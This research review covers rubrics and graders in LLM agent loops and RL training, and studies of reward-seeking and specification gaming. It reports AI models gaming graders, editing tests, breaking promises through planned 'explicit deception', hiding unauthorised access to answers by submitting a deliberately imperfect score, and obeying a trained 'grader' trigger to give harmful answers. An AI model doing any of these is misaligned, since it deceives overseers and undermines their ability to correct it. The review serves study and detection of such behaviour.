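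Anthropic built this kind of loop into its outcomes feature, which it opened to developers in May (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). A developer supplies a task description and a rubric. After each draft, a separate grader checks the work without seeing the agent's reasoning, then reports which criteria failed and why. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the loop ends when the grader finds that the work meets the rubric or after a set number of rounds, three by default and 20 at most.

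Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, demonstrate the feature with a one-page brief about the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The writing agent saw a list of seven topics, but only the grader saw the stricter rubric, which defined what counted as covering each one. For example, the brief had to give a charging company's profit or loss and cite the company's official annual or quarterly report. The grader also had to open every cited page and find the exact words quoted.

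| Draft | Topics passed | What the grader rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 of 7 | No figure for the fees that utilities charge for peak power; a news article cited for the company's loss |
| Second | 6 of 7 | A press release cited for the loss, though it came from the regulator's website |
| Third | 7 of 7 | Nothing |

The agent therefore learned the detailed criteria only by failing them. Nowicki and Bhat say that putting the rubric in the agent's prompt would help it work toward the criteria, but the agent would still be grading its own work and wouldn't go back to check a quotation it thought it remembered. This is plausible, and the second rejection was for a mistake that a less careful check would miss.

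The grader may have missed an outdated figure too. The rubric asked for the company's *most recent* report, but the approved brief gave the loss for 2024. The example dates from May 2026, when the report for 2025 should already have been available. If it was, the grader passed a criterion with several parts when the brief met only some of them, which is the most common grading error Mahmoud and colleagues found.

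Passing a bad draft matters more here than unfairly rejecting a good one because, as Nowicki and Bhat point out, a grader that is too strict adds a round, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with a bad draft. They warn that graders approve everything unless the rubric makes them produce evidence. For example, a grader told to check that the brief "covers" a topic can skim for a paragraph on that topic and pass the brief.

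### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic reports that the success rate was up to 10 points higher with outcomes than with an ordinary prompting loop, and that the hardest tasks improved most. On its internal benchmarks for creating files, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations.

These are Anthropic's internal figures for a product it sells, and "up to" describes the best case. The announcement doesn't say how many tasks the tests included or how Anthropic judged success. If success meant satisfying the same rubric the grader enforced, some of the gain was guaranteed, because the loop keeps sending work back until it satisfies that rubric. The gain is much more impressive if Anthropic used separate tests or human reviewers. The comparison also depends on whether the standard loop got as many attempts, since an agent may improve its work just by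 trying again.

### Feedback checked against known answers

In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) use agents that search the web to answer difficult factual questions. The criteria guide the feedback the agents receive, but their final answers are checked against a separate answer key. This avoids the problem of scoring work on the criteria that shaped it.

The team first studied how such agents fail. Two annotators compared an agent's failed attempts with human solutions and recorded 555 errors, which the team sorted into 13 types. Relying on the wrong sources was among the most common, and drawing conclusions too early was another. This list of failures serves as a general rubric for every question. The verifier, called DeepVerifier, uses it in four steps:

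1. It summarises what the agent did, which takes 8.2 million tokens on average in full.
2. It compares the summary with the list and writes up to three questions about the most doubtful claims, such as whether a source really gives a certain figure.
3. A second agent looks up the answers.
4. A judge rates the original answer from 1 to 4. If the rating is 1 or 2, the judge tells the agent what to do differently, and the agent tries again.

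The table shows the share of correct answers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, as both agent and verifier.

| Benchmark | No feedback | Best round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 52% | 60% | 59% |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 41% | 47% | 44% |
| BrowseComp | 5% | 10% | 9% |

The improvement on GAIA amounts to about 11 more correct answers out of 165. Nearly all of it came from questions that required web browsing, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on the rest rose by about one point. GPT-4.1 gained only about two points overall.

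More feedback didn't always help. On XBench-DeepSearch, accuracy reached 47% after the second round and fell to 41% after the third. The final column is a better guide to the accuracy a user would get, because nobody can pick the best round without knowing the answers.

Progress stops because the verifier makes mistakes. On the browsing questions, it caught 71% of the wrong answers, but a quarter of the answers it rejected were right. The agent corrected many wrong answers in the early rounds. In later rounds, fewer fixable answers remained, while the verifier kept rejecting some correct ones. Wrong answers that the verifier accepted stayed wrong, because the loop ends when it accepts an answer.

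Giving the verifier narrow questions to check made it more accurate. A judge that couldn't look anything up was always right when it rejected an answer, but it caught only 14% of the wrong ones. An agent that could search the web but didn't break the problem down caught 48%. It tended to solve the whole task again and made the same errors as the original agent.

This is good evidence that feedback can improve the work, but weaker evidence that the improvement comes from knowing the criteria. Wan and colleagues let the judge suggest the correct answer if the verifier had found it, so some of the gain may come from the verifier's extra research. They also don't report how well the agent does when it retries the same number of times without feedback.

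### Criteria that disappear during training

A model in training can learn only from good answers it writes. If none of its 16 answers to a question mentions a drug interaction, GRPO can't reinforce mentioning it. Showing the model some of the criteria makes such answers more likely. But users won't supply a rubric with their questions, so the model has to learn to write those answers without one.

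Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, borrow the idea of *scaffolding* from education, where a teacher gives a learner support and gradually withdraws it. Their method, RuscaRL, uses the rubric both to score answers and as help in writing them. Within each group of $G$ answers, the share of the criteria in the prompt for answer $i$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}} \times \frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

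Here $t$ is the progress of training, from 0 to 1. The first fraction removes the criteria as training proceeds. Zhou and colleagues chose $\alpha = 125$ and $t_0 = 0.2$, so the removal is quite sudden. In a run of 500 steps, the number of criteria shown falls from 90% of its original level to 10% between about steps 91 and 109. The second fraction varies the number of criteria within a group of answers. With eight answers and a rubric of 14 criteria, the first answer gets all 14 at the start of training, the next gets 12, and so on down to the last, which gets none.

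The judge scores every answer on the full rubric. When the method updates the model, it calculates each answer's probability with the criteria removed from the prompt. An aided answer that scores well therefore becomes more likely when the model is given only the user's question.

The prompt also tells the model that mentioning the criteria, or indicating that it has seen them, "would be considered cheating and is strictly prohibited". This is partly practical, since an answer that refers to a rubric would make no sense to a user. But it also gives the model practice in hiding what it knows about its grading, which could matter in models that already reason about their grader. The paper doesn't test whether the habit carries over to other situations.

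The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HealthBench and LLMEval-Med use LLM judges, while MedQA is a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

| Training | HealthBench (500 prompts) | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Rubric used only as the reward | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| All criteria in the prompt throughout | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| Criteria shown, then withdrawn (RuscaRL) | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 |

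Of the 33-point gain on HealthBench, 28.6 points came from ordinary training on rubric scores. Showing the model the criteria and then withdrawing them added the other 4.4, but only 1.2 points on MedQA, the most independent of the three tests. When the criteria stayed in the prompt throughout, the model gained less than half as much on HealthBench as it did from ordinary rubric training, probably because it had come to depend on them. When the team first trained the model on GPT-4.1's answers, RuscaRL's lead on HealthBench shrank to 1.4 points, which suggests that good examples can provide much of the same benefit.

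### The drop when the help stops

A second team got much worse results from the same method. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters using RuscaRL's published settings. In the two runs they show, one on writing and one on chat, the reward collapsed around step 100, when the criteria disappeared. It then recovered slowly but was still below its starting level at step 500.

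Some drop is expected, since a model should score higher when it can read the rubric, but the final results are more worrying. Across eight benchmarks, RuscaRL averaged 48.2 with the smaller model and 58.9 with the larger one, while ordinary rubric training averaged 56.2 and 67.2. The larger model's creative writing score fell from 64.9 before training to 42.8 after.

These results contradict Zhou and colleagues' findings. The two studies used different models and training data, and Hou and colleagues were testing RuscaRL as a rival to their own method. Their RuscaRL runs also penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point, while their ordinary rubric runs didn't. Withdrawing the criteria therefore may not have caused the whole loss, but the results do show that RuscaRL doesn't work reliably in new settings.

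Hou and colleagues blame the mixing of aided and unaided answers in one group. The aided answers raise the group's average score, which lowers the advantage of every answer the model wrote by itself. Their own method, RISE-RL, keeps the two apart:

1. The model writes eight answers without help.
2. The method multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of answers that failed it, and picks the five criteria with the highest totals.
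3. The model writes eight more answers with those five criteria in its prompt.
4. The method keeps only the aided answers that beat the unaided average on the full rubric.
5. The model learns from these in a separate update, which concentrates on words it was unlikely to write without help.

In the two runs described, the help stops after 60 to 80 steps and ordinary rubric training continues. This method averaged 57.5 with the smaller model and 70.5 with the larger one, which is 1.3 and 3.3 points higher than ordinary rubric training. The larger model also improved by more than three points on each of two multiple-choice tests, MedQA and GPQA-Diamond, so its gain wasn't limited to rubric scores.

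The team also varied when the help stopped, using the larger model and medical prompts:

| Help stops at step | HealthBench | MedQA | Average of three medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help) | 57.9 | 78.2 | 70.9 |
| 20 | 58.5 | 80.7 | 72.0 |
| 40 | 59.3 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| 60 | 59.4 | 81.6 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 59.2 | 80.6 | 72.0 |
| Never | 56.0 | 80.2 | 71.1 |

Permanent help led to a lower HealthBench score than ordinary rubric training but a higher MedQA score. Temporary help did better than permanent help on average. The reported variation comes from testing the same trained model several times, not from repeating the training, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

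### Too much help removes the lesson

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, explain why strong help can stop a model from learning. Suppose each attempt at a task simply passes or fails. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With eight attempts per group and a 5% success rate, about 34% of groups contain both successes and failures. Help that raises the success rate to 50% increases that share to 99%, but help that raises it to 95% returns the share to 34% and gives the model less practice working without help. Rubrics give partial credit, so identical scores are less common, but the same reasoning applies less strongly.

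In their method, a teacher model, GPT-5.5, reviews the student model's recent attempts every ten training steps, identifies problems and writes advice for each type of task. It tests new advice on separate tasks before using it. At most half of the groups receive the advice, so the student also trains without it. The advice consists of strategies and hints, not rubric criteria, so the results apply to rubrics only by analogy.

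The team tested variants of the method on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. The simulation determines success, so no LLM judge is involved, and the student gets no advice during the test.

| Advice during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Revised and tested, in at most half of the groups | 93.9% |
| Revised and tested, in every group | 86.0% |
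| Revised but not tested | 79.8% |
| Fixed list of skills from another project | 78.6% |

With constant advice, the student scored 0.7 points below the baseline model, which was trained with none. That gap is too small to show that constant advice did harm, especially as the baseline figure comes from an earlier paper, but it does show that constant advice erased the whole benefit. Poor advice lowered the score much more than constant advice. The fixed list, which wasn't written for this student and couldn't change as the student improved, left it eight points below the baseline.

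### Criteria that the question gives away

A prompt can disclose criteria even when the developer hides the rubric. Many rubrics for research plans come from published papers, and a model often writes the question and the criteria from the same passages. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in existing datasets, 11.9–34.1% of the criteria can be inferred from the question alone. If a third of a rubric's equally weighted criteria repeat the question, a plan could earn up to a third of the points by paraphrasing the question.

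Overlap between a question and its rubric is sometimes appropriate: if a user asks for a 200-word email, the rubric should check the length. But overlap is a problem when the rubric is supposed to measure whether a model can devise a good method and the question already describes that method.

PaperGym addresses this by drawing the question from each paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. This reduced the share of inferable criteria to 3.7%.

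Wang and colleagues then showed the criteria to a teacher instead of the policy. The teacher is the same model with the rubric in its prompt. The policy writes a plan without the rubric, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. A second stage of ordinary GRPO training uses the rubric as the reward. For Qwen3 models of three sizes, the two stages together raised the average score on five benchmarks by 4.8 to 5.6 points over the untrained models. This order worked better than either stage alone or the reverse order.

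DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the task-specific criteria for the training data and also scored the benchmarks, so the gains may partly reflect its biases. Two of the five benchmarks came from the same pipeline as the training data. A comparison by human experts, like the one Goel and colleagues ran, would show whether a model that learned from a teacher that saw the rubric writes better plans or has only learned to meet the kind of criteria DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes.

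## When does knowing the criteria or the grader distort behaviour?

Knowing the criteria or the grader distorts behaviour when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want and the model follows the grader rather than the user. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. In the clearest experiment, a late version of one OpenAI model broke a promise 87% of the time when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

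Following stated criteria is usually just following instructions. If a user asks for a 200-word email and says that longer ones will lose marks, a model that stops at 200 words satisfies both the user and the grader. But if the model learns that an automated grader gives full marks to any email containing the word "synergy", adding the word to a condolence email would satisfy only the grader. The 200-word email doesn't show whether a model follows users or graders, because the text would be the same either way.

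In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require this, since the policies in CHERRL could learn to praise themselves without any idea of a judge. A reward-seeking model would still behave very well if its grader were perfect.

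### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest test for reward-seeking would state the grader's preference in the prompt and check whether the model follows it. But a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognise the test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that, so it passes the test even though it is seeking reward.

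The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other documents that take a false claim for granted. The model under study then trains on them as ordinary text. The documents describe what graders and other parties prefer but never how an AI responds, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

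A single false belief would leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that graders like single quotation marks may switch to them because it assumes users like them too. Similarly, in early tests, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

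The solution was to create a conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks and that users prefer double ones. Another copy learns the reverse. Write $R$ for the share of a copy's answers that use mostly single marks. Then

$$\text{gap} = R_{\text{grader prefers single}} - R_{\text{grader prefers double}}$$

If the first copy uses single marks in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both the user and the grader would have a gap near zero. Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers often convert them to log-odds before subtracting.

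The study also tested two other matters of taste in Python, whether to use list comprehensions or explicit loops and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. None of these choices has a right answer, so the model has little independent reason to change its choice. The study set the grader's preferences in turn against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU regulations.

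To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. In most comparisons, the method correctly identified the party a copy was trained to please. However, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four coding tests. They attribute this partly to weak training, since the original model already leaned that way. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that a change between two versions of a model is more trustworthy than any single gap.

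### Reward-seeking over o3's training

The team then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and left out safety training, so these checkpoints differ from the o3 that the public used. The team fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on style grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party it competed with. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gaps between the parties changed comparatively little, though they should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The grader's influence clearly increased on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on the other two main tests, including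 the most realistic one.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment, testing honesty instead. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these two demands. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts per figure.

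| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small early and large late.

The 87% doesn't show that praise for finishing at any cost made the late checkpoint dishonest, because it broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from doing so. It could therefore keep its word, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

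The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in unmeasured ways. Differences in how convincing the documents were could bias the gap at any one checkpoint, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew during training, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents.

A separate comparison suggests that learning to cheat strengthens reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over loops and list expressions, rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them. Kimi may have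 changed less because it learned less, which Redwood also thought during training. Another possible reason is that the documents describe OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean less to another company's model.

### Why written reasoning isn't enough

Reading a model's reasoning would be much easier than training dozens of copies of it, and some of the o3 checkpoints' reasoning is very explicit. In one attempt at the promise task, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests. It planned what it called "explicit deception" and used the forbidden tool.

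In an earlier study of the same run, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.0% of attempts early in training and 20.6% late in training. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, checkpoints from that run also opened a grading script or searched for one in up to a third of attempts.

But Højmark and colleagues don't treat the reasoning as the cause of the behaviour. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to its actions. In their tests of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of attempts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of attempts, the model took such an action without mentioning the grader. Similarly, Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of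 grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Changing a model's beliefs and measuring its behaviour avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on what the model writes. But this works only if the model acts on the false documents, and a more capable model might notice that they were planted.

### A user who claims to be the grader

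In ordinary use, anyone can claim to be a model's grader. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) includes a small experiment in which each test conversation opens with a paragraph from "John", who says he scores the model's answers during training and marks down hedging and partial answers. He asks the model to keep the conversation secret, then makes a harmful request.

Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without John's introduction. The researchers then trained it for 150 steps, rewarding full answers to harmful requests when the introduction was present and penalising them when it was absent. The training also included borderline and harmless requests.

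By the end of training, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of 313 new requests with the introduction and to under 1% without it. Midway through, it had answered up to a third of the requests even when the introduction was missing. The behaviour also occurred with a paraphrase that avoided the original trigger words, and occurred less often when the user instead denied being a grader. The model had therefore learned something about the meaning of the claim as well as its wording.

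This experiment shows that training can tie harmful behaviour to a claim about grading. It doesn't show that models generally obey people who make such claims, since this model ignored John until it earned reward for obeying him. The experiment was also a single run on a small model. Khursheed and colleagues describe the introduction as an arbitrary trigger, and in their main experiment the trigger was a request written as a mathematics problem. When they rewarded harmful answers to these requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps.

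In 94% of the harmful answers to John, the model's reasoning cited the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply. In 22%, it noted that the conversation might be a test. In the main experiment, models that Khursheed and colleagues had first trained to follow a written set of rules justified 92% of their harmful answers to mathematics problems by arguing that the rules didn't apply. One described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". The reward was much the same in both experiments but the justification changed with the prompt, so the model may have used whatever excuse was available rather than complied in order to please its grader.

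### How reasoning training affects gaming

The o3 study followed one company's training run. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for the same trend in four pairs of open-weight models, each pair taken from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It used eight situations in which the easiest way to score well is one that developers or users wouldn't want, and it didn't alter the models' beliefs.

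In one test, the model has to summarise an article, but the file with the task is empty. A script checks only the format, so an invented summary passes. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. A third test measures whether a customer service bot shares its rating link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones.

Gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. A 32% increase would take a rate of 25% to 33%. The average relative increase was 301% in the three coding situations and 43% in the other five. All the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems, so this fits the idea that models game most where training rewarded them most. Some of the increase reflects skill, though, because a few of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat.

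Letting a model reason for longer had a much weaker effect. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the higher level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. For every model, more reasoning reduced gaming in at least one situation. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting. Models therefore don't seem to need long deliberation about the grader in order to game it.

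In some of the situations, gaming is hard to distinguish from following instructions. In one multiple-choice test, the prompt says that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, so a model may pick it to follow the user's instructions. Similarly, a bot that doesn't ask an angry customer for feedback may be showing tact rather than gaming. These ambiguities could inflate the absolute rates of gaming, but they matter less when comparing a model before and after training.

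### Does gaming an openly flawed criterion spread?

*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), is a set of 1,073 short tasks in 35 categories. Each task's prompt includes a flawed grading method. One task is to write a thank-you note, graded by the number of phrases such as "grateful". Another is to write a guide to smartphone battery problems, graded by the number of distinct solutions. An answer games the task if it raises the count in a way that makes the note or guide worse.

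Taylor and colleagues trained models on answers that gamed the metric used to grade them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that the models then gamed new kinds of tasks and in some cases misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. This is striking because the training examples were harmless. But the models learned by imitating answers already chosen for gaming the metric, which teaches cheating more directly than most training does. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues consider the tasks toy-like and unrealistic.

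The survey also describes later work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that learn to game rewards through reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat in realistic coding environments later showed sabotage-like behaviour, cooperated with malicious goals and pretended to be aligned.

Khursheed and colleagues found that cheating spread much less. They trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could cheat on, and its cheating rate on new coding tasks with impossible tests rose from 3% to 38%. On the *School of Reward Hacks* prompts, where it already gamed often, the rate rose only slightly. Harmful actions in simulated office scenarios became slightly more common, while the most blatant misalignment stayed near zero. The training lasted only 50 steps, and a larger model or a longer run might generalise more.

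The models with written rules, including one never to game an evaluation, showed a similar divide. After the same training, they still learned to cheat on code, but they gamed the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. A habit of gaming learned in one setting doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and neither does a rule against it.

### A script or a person

The type of grader can matter as well as the criteria. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, an early research update, tested this by directly changing the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B. It used 270 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a script would verify the answer or a person would evaluate it. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions gave a direction that could be added to push the model towards "a script will check this" or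 subtracted to push it towards "a person will read this".

Pushing the model towards a human grader made it more willing to accept a lower score for a better answer on *School of Reward Hacks*. Pushing it towards a script made it more violent in text adventure games and more harmful in two of three office scenarios. But pushing it towards a human grader also made it more sycophantic and made it cheat more on coding tasks with impossible tests. In a chess game that it could win by tampering with files, pushing it towards a script made it think more about cheating but did not clearly make it cheat more.

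A commenter on the post pointed out that the prompts also changed both the grader and the criteria, because a script usually checks for a correct answer while a person judges overall quality. The commenter separated the two and measured gaming by how far the model's score on the stated metric exceeded the general quality of its answers.

| What the steering changed | Pushed towards a person or overall quality | Pushed towards a script or exact correctness |
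|---|---|---|
| Both together | 5 | 32 |
| Only who grades | 8 | 30 |
| Only what they grade | 11 | 16 |
| Nothing meaningful (random direction) | 17 | 14 |

Gaming depended mostly on who was grading. Harmful actions in the office scenarios seemed to depend more on what was being graded, but this is weak evidence because at this strength even the random direction changed one of those rates by 46 points. The commenter described the analysis as rushed, and both sets of results come from one fairly small model. The post's researchers plan to compare grading by rubric with other kinds of grading, which would be more directly relevant to rubric training.

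People also change their work depending on who they expect to grade it. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images. All of them saw the same three criteria, but about half expected ChatGPT to grade them and the rest expected a person. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters against 229) and pasted text into more of them (20.1% against 10.4%), which suggests outside help. Their captions were not clearly worse, since ChatGPT scored them slightly lower (6.05 against 6.32 out of 9) but human graders scored them slightly higher (5.07 against 4.97). Both kinds of grader favoured the group expecting a person only after an adjustment for length, which is debatable because the expected grader had itself affected length.

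### Scheming or guessing what the examiner wants

Models might follow their graders for several reasons. The most worrying is *scheming*, in which a model has its own goals and pleases the grader to protect them, for example by avoiding further training that would change them.

A more ordinary explanation comes from psychology. People in an experiment often guess what it is about and behave accordingly, and the cues they rely on are called *demand characteristics*. Language models have read a great deal about AI training and testing, so some of their reasoning will include guesses about what a grader will reward. When the grader is imperfect, a good guess raises the score, and reinforcement learning then makes such guessing more common. This can happen even if the model has no hidden goal or desire for reward.

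The o3 results fit this explanation well. Reasoning about evaluation increased during capabilities-focused training, and in one of the examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, the model names graders as its ultimate priority and mentions no further aim. They also cite an incident in which Claude Mythos Preview obtained the answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Concealment looks more like scheming, but it would also help a model aiming only for a good score.

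Contrastive belief updates can't show whether a model is guessing what the grader wants or scheming, because in either case its behaviour would change with its beliefs about the grader. A better test would be to convince the model that nobody is grading it. A model that had been guessing should return to the task, while a scheming model would have a chance to pursue its own goal. The result would be hard to interpret if the model didn't believe that it was ungraded. The steering post favours a third explanation, in which training ties habits to particular settings and the model needs no clear idea of a grader.

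Guessing and habit can explain the evidence so far without hidden goals, so they are the simpler explanations. This is only partly reassuring, because a broken promise does the same damage whatever its cause. A model that has learned to guess what graders want may also do well on safety tests by guessing which answers they want.

### When visible criteria help

Criteria are most likely to improve the work when they describe what the user wants and an honest answer can satisfy them. Most of the distortion in these experiments appeared when one of these conditions failed. For example, a model given an empty file can't write a true summary, and padding a guide to battery problems to raise a count makes it less useful. Qin and colleagues' attacker exploited rubrics with the same problem. Even sound criteria can have side effects. Anthropic's phrase "museum quality" pushed Claude's web designs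 towards one style.

The effect also depends on training history. The early and late o3 checkpoints were given the same documents and the same promise but behaved very differently. Developers therefore can't assume that a rubric safe to show one model will be safe to show its successor, especially after more reinforcement learning.

None of these studies gave one model the same tasks with and without seeing the rubric, then had people judge the work without seeing the rubric themselves. Højmark et al. changed what the model believed about the grader, and Almog et al. showed both groups the same criteria. Zhou et al. and Hou et al. varied whether a model saw the rubric, but only during training.

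A direct comparison would need a sound rubric and a deliberately flawed one, each shown to the agent in some attempts and hidden in others. If showing the sound rubric raised both the rubric score and people's ratings, the agent would be doing better work. If showing the flawed rubric raised the score but lowered people's ratings, the difference between the two would measure the distortion.

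## How can gaming be detected and reduced?

Developers can often detect gaming that exploits a judge's mistakes, and can reduce it by changing the reward, the rubric or the judge. None of the methods tested so far stops it completely, and most offer little protection when the rubric leaves out something important. Nearly all the evidence that these methods work comes from evaluations by other models rather than by people.

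### Checking with a second judge

The most direct check is to have a stronger judge regrade a sample of answers during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini supplies the reward, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 also grades the policy's answers to prompts from outside the training data. The size of the gap between their scores means little, because one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make GPT-4o-mini's score rise while Claude's falls, so that pattern is a strong warning sign of gaming. It isn't proof, because a judge's errors can change as the policy's style changes.

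Claude costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini for the same text, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer. Goel and colleagues similarly used a stronger judge to decide when to stop training. Their human experts never saw plans from later in the run, so we can't tell from the experts' preference how much stopping early helped.

### Comparing the policy with itself

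Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. A model that has learned what a rubric asks for should write much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric. Their *self-internalization gap* measures how far the policy is from that point:

1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. They calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view.
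3. They remove the rubric and calculate the probability of the same answers again.

Write $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token of answer $o_{ij}$, the $j$-th answer to prompt $i$. With $N$ prompts and $K$ answers to each,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy generated these answers with the rubric in its context. Suppose the log-probability per token averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is then −0.3, so a typical token is about 1.35 times as likely when the rubric is in context. As the policy learns the rubric, the gap shrinks towards zero.

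In the four main training runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two quantities that rise early in training will correlate to some extent, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, it stopped closing partway through the run. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop. Larger policies showed the same pattern, and Mahmoud and colleagues ruled out longer answers as the explanation.

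An error of 100 steps is large in a medical run of about 450 steps, but it may do little harm. The panel's score fell only slightly over the second half of the weak-judge run, so a developer who stopped 100 steps late would have kept most of the gain.

However, the gap doesn't measure the rubric's quality, so a policy that fully absorbed a bad rubric would look like a success. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model. The standard for the peaks was also a panel of models, and the team trained only once per setting.

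### Reading the training log

Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for gaming in the log of a training run. The agent sees each prompt, rubric, answer and total score, but not the clean judge's score or the bonus for the planted bias. It first compares early answers with late ones to find a habit that has become more common. It then writes code to measure that habit, narrows down the training step at which it emerged, and examines high-scoring answers for evidence. It raises an alarm only if a suspicion survives these checks.

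The table compares its estimates with the onsets that the researchers calculated from the hidden scores. Claude Code is a general coding agent, and the table shows its results with the model that performed best overall. The fixed monitor examines each training step separately.

| Run | Onset (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
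| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, wording | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | missed |
| HealthBench, wording | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | missed |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | missed |
| **Total error in steps** | | **120** | **198** | **217 over three runs** |

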